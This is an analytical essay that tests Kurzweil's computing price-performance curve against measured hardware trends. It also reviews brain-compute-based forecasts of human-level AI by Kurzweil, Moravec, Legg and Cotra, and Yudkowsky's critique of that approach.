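In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 by matching conventional processors' scores on standard tests to chip prices. The processors became about a hundred times faster after 2000, while Kurzweil's formula predicts a roughly four-million-fold rise in price-performance by 2023. To match the formula, processor prices would also have had to fall by a factor of about 40,000.

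When Coyle and Hampton included graphics processors and cloud computing, they found that the cost of computing had kept falling rapidly, with the decline slowing only since the mid-2010s. That date is approximate, because they chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the trend could change. They thought that AI and wider use of the cloud might speed up the decline again.

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI reported that calculations per second per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years among 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time had fallen below one year by 2021.

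A former chip designer who replied to the 2023 forum post found a slowdown in the best available hardware too. Price-performance improved a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, but the next hundredfold took nine years and the one after that eleven. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about eleven months to about twenty. On these figures, computing continued to improve very quickly after 2000, but the rate of improvement fell, whereas Kurzweil's formula predicts that it should rise.

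### Charts that stay on the curve

Some popular charts still show the trend continuing. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson published an extended version of Kurzweil's chart and described it as a double exponential that had held for more than a century. Each point is the best price-performance of its day, which is reasonable for studying the frontier. As a result, the chart moves from conventional processors to graphics processors and then to AI chips, and so from general-purpose arithmetic to the shorter calculations of neural networks. A later version covers 128 years, and its last point, for 2026, is a prediction.

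The 2023 forum post made a stronger claim. It argued that forecasters who reported doubling times of two to three years were measuring only the late, flattening part of the S-curve for graphics processors. It also argued that a new paradigm could return computing to the long-term curve, which would mean a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with tenfold under a simple exponential.

The post's evidence was the RX 7600, which falls short of Kurzweil's formula by a factor of 135, though the post's author considered it essentially on trend. The gap is easy to overlook on a chart covering twenty powers of ten because it takes up only about a tenth of the height. The thousandfold figure was also rough, since it came from a curve the author had fitted by eye. Kurzweil's formula gives 260-fold for the same seven years.

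Other commenters asked why anyone should expect a double exponential, and pointed to physical limits on transistor size and the energy per operation. The author replied that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster, through larger production runs and cheaper manufacturing. That is true, but buyers benefit only if sellers pass on the savings, and the RTX 5090 provided almost no more 8-bit computing per dollar than the card it replaced.

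One commenter asked how well the method would have predicted the past. Kurzweil's 2001 formula is a useful test because it was a forecast of this kind, and after 22 years it was too high by a factor of 13 to 210. A thousandfold gain by 2030 would require a doubling about every eight months from 2023, while a tenfold gain would require one every 25 months. The measured trends are much closer to the 25-month rate.

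## How has the curve been used to forecast AI?

Kurzweil dated human-level AI by estimating how many calculations per second a human brain performs, finding the point on his curve where $1,000 buys that many, and allowing some further years for software. For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

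He called this figure conservatively high. It is based on every connection working at full speed, though few neurons ever fire 200 times a second. It could still be too low if much of the brain's useful computation happens inside the neurons.

### Missed dates for the hardware

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match a brain in 2019. His 2001 essay gives about 2020 in one passage and about 2023 in another. The later date comes from his formula, which reaches 2 × 10^16 in late 2023.

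Computers missed all three dates. In 2023, $1,000 worth of an H100 performed about 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, short of Kurzweil's estimate by a factor of 150. The same amount spent on a 2025 RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of 48 with 8-bit numbers, or 12 if the card uses 4-bit numbers and skips zeros. Correcting for inflation since 1999 would roughly halve these gaps. If price-performance keeps doubling every two and a half years, as it did for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021, the 8-bit figure will reach Kurzweil's estimate in about 2039. His forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected them to match a brain by 2010, and they reached that speed around 2012.

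### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil thought human-level AI would require software as well as hardware. He expected engineers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain in fine detail and copying it, eventually using robots the size of blood cells to scan it from inside. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, ten years after his first date for the hardware, 2019. When he moved the hardware date to 2023, he kept the 2029 prediction, which left six years for the software instead of ten.

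Kurzweil set the singularity, the point at which change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, at 2045. In his 2005 book he estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together perform. A trillion dollars, his figure for a year's spending, would buy a billion times that. This date depends on the curve much more than his 2029 date does. If price-performance doubles only every two and a half years from the RTX 5090 onward, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in 2045, and a trillion dollars will buy about as many as all human brains perform.

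Kurzweil has not changed either date. In 2024 he told Science Friday that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029 and probably sooner, meaning it could pass for human in conversation. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on a podcast giving the same year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost everything people can. He still stood by 2029 in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu).

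### What an error in the brain estimate costs

Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by only a few years. This is true if his curve is right. His formula gives a doubling time of about 0.9 years in 2023, so a tenfold error, which is 3.3 doublings, would move a date by about three years.

| Error in the brain estimate | Doubling every 0.9 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
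|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 6 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 times | 9 years | 25 years |

At the measured rate, the forecast depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and published estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second, 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure.

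Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that its special-purpose chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with one thirtieth of that power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody had measured that fraction.

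Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. If we count 8-bit multiplications, which is generous, $1,000 worth of an H100 arguably met that target in 2023. The same chip fell short of Kurzweil's target by a factor of 150.

### Moravec's and Legg's forecasts

Moravec's dates for AI itself have changed more. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which reviews methods of forecasting AI, he predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. By 1999 he had changed his forecast to 2040. Supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second, the speed he had specified in 1988, well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

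In his 1998 paper, Moravec argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when "original-model humans" were so cheap, so AI would have to wait until a machine brain cost about $1,000. This prediction turned out to be wrong, because a company can train a model once on very expensive hardware and then run many copies of it. Moravec had seen this possibility in the same paper, where he imagined large computers at a factory learning from huge collections of examples and passing the results on to many smaller robots.

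In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson also asked whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. He pointed out that if it depended on the typical computer, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Leading AI companies have since moved some way towards giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

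Others used the same method. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, read Kurzweil's 1999 book and came to see a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, as JD Supra's *Shane Legg's Vision* recounts. In a 2023 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said the book gave him the idea that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, and that anyone who found algorithms able to use them would benefit.

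Legg's argument doesn't depend on an exact figure for the brain's computing power, so the missed hardware dates weaken it less than they weaken Kurzweil's. He still gives a 50% chance by 2028, but for what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

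### Does hardware supply the software?

Many AI researchers used to think that hardware wasn't limiting their progress. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, considered the computers of the early 1970s powerful enough already and thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related objection in 2011. They argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially because each discovery about the brain reveals more complexity, which slows the next discovery. They called this the complexity brake.

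In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored his 2005 book, which he had written to answer such criticism. He also argued that software improves quickly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Progress on one well-defined problem is weak evidence about progress on the software of a mind. But AI has since advanced enormously without a detailed theory of the brain, so the complexity brake has mattered much less than Allen and Greaves expected.

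Another worry is that exponential growth in computing may produce only modest gains in ability. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, used chess as an example. Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. From the 1980s onward, the best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line, although their hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, the intelligence of a self-improving machine would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

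The line is straight partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Steady gains were also enough to take chess programs past every human player. The example therefore counts much more against the runaway growth that Kurzweil expects by 2045 than against human-level AI in 2029.

### Cotra's biological anchors

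Kurzweil and Moravec had forecast when a computer could run as fast as a brain. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, adapted their method to forecast when someone could afford to train a sufficiently capable AI. Training compute is a total number of calculations, while Kurzweil's figure for the brain is in calculations per second. At his rate, a brain performs about 2 × 10^25 calculations in thirty years, which is close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 was not a human-level AI, so that much calculation was evidently not enough to produce one with the methods of the time.

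Cotra considered several possible computing requirements. Some assumed a network that runs at about the speed of a brain but needs far more experience than a child. These requirements depend heavily on how long the network has to act before its trainers can tell how well it did. If that takes a year rather than a second, each lesson requires about 30 million times as much computation. For the highest requirement, Cotra added up the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each possibility a weight and, according to Epoch AI's summary of her model, reserved 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low.

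She then projected how much computation a developer could afford, based on trends in the price of computing and the willingness to spend. A third trend, algorithmic progress, reduced the computation required. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

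One of Cotra's adjustments looks weak in hindsight. She assumed that AI would need a few hundred times as much computation as a brain for the same result, partly because human technology often lags behind nature. She compared, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they were poor evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

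### Yudkowsky's case against the brain

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imagined versions of forecasters who had used it. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody could graph the other two, and not knowing either one was enough to ruin the forecast.

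Yudkowsky compared the method with a forecast based on energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. Neurons are slow and work in parallel, while chips can perform billions of steps one after another, so a well-designed AI might need far less computation than a brain.

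Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec replies that evolution found intelligence by blind search, so engineers with as much computing power should not find it too hard. Yudkowsky answers that computers should then already have matched the agility and vision of spiders. Defenders of Cotra's report replied instead that the anchors put rough bounds on the date and did not have to pinpoint it.

Yudkowsky had also challenged Kurzweil in person in about 2004. Kurzweil's charts showed computing following the same curve for decades after human-level AI arrived. Yudkowsky asked why AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would not break the trend. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep computing on the curve. This fits his view that better tools drive the acceleration, but it does not explain why a large change in the tools should leave the fitted curve unchanged.

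### Where the growth came from

By February 2026 there was enough data to check Cotra's inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing but had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency had roughly tripled each year.

Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of about 70% a year, but she used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a broader task. Later work showed that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered, than on easy ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

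The review found that no new paradigm had upset the calculation and that more computation had kept measurably improving AI, which favours Cotra over Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky had thought her dates too late, and they were late because of her estimate for knowledge of algorithms, one of two inputs he had said nobody could graph. A 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and added AI's own contribution to research, originally gave a date in the early 2040s. With updated inputs, it gives 2030.

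Effective compute, a measure that combines computation and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of three. The table splits the growth in computation further, assuming that spending grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance doubles every two and a half years, and attributes the remainder to longer training runs. Because the factors multiply, the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

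| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.0 times | 46% |
| Higher spending | 2.5 times | 38% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.3 times | 12% |
| Longer training runs | 1.1 times | 4% |

Kurzweil's curve covers only the third row, about an eighth of the total. The figures are rough, and the rows are not independent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that new algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers use more computation, and cheap computing made large training runs affordable. But a forecaster in 2020 who knew the future price of chips exactly would still have missed most of the growth. The spending growth in the second row also can't last long, because spending that grows 2.5-fold a year rises almost a hundredfold in five years.

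### Judging the 2029 forecast

AI systems are managing longer and longer tasks. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported, citing measurements by the research organisation METR, that they could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were making progress on those that take hours and would soon reach those that take a day. Replacing skilled workers entirely is harder. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that an AI able to outperform an AI company's whole coding staff would arrive in about 2032.

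Whether 2029 looks early or late depends on the milestone, and wording alone can move forecast dates by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Both survey milestones are much harder to meet than passing for human in conversation or Legg's minimal AGI.

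The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have done better than most of their contemporaries would have. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for taking the growth of computing seriously so early. He also predicted that computers would learn by reading the world's literature. That prediction is much closer to how language models learned than his plan to copy the brain was.

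But a correct date would not show that Kurzweil's method works. The method relied on $1,000 buying a brain's worth of computation several years before 2029, and at the present pace that will not happen until the 2030s. Moravec had earlier used the same method and arrived at 2010. If Kurzweil is right about 2029, it will be largely because spending and better algorithms made up for chips that improved more slowly than he expected.
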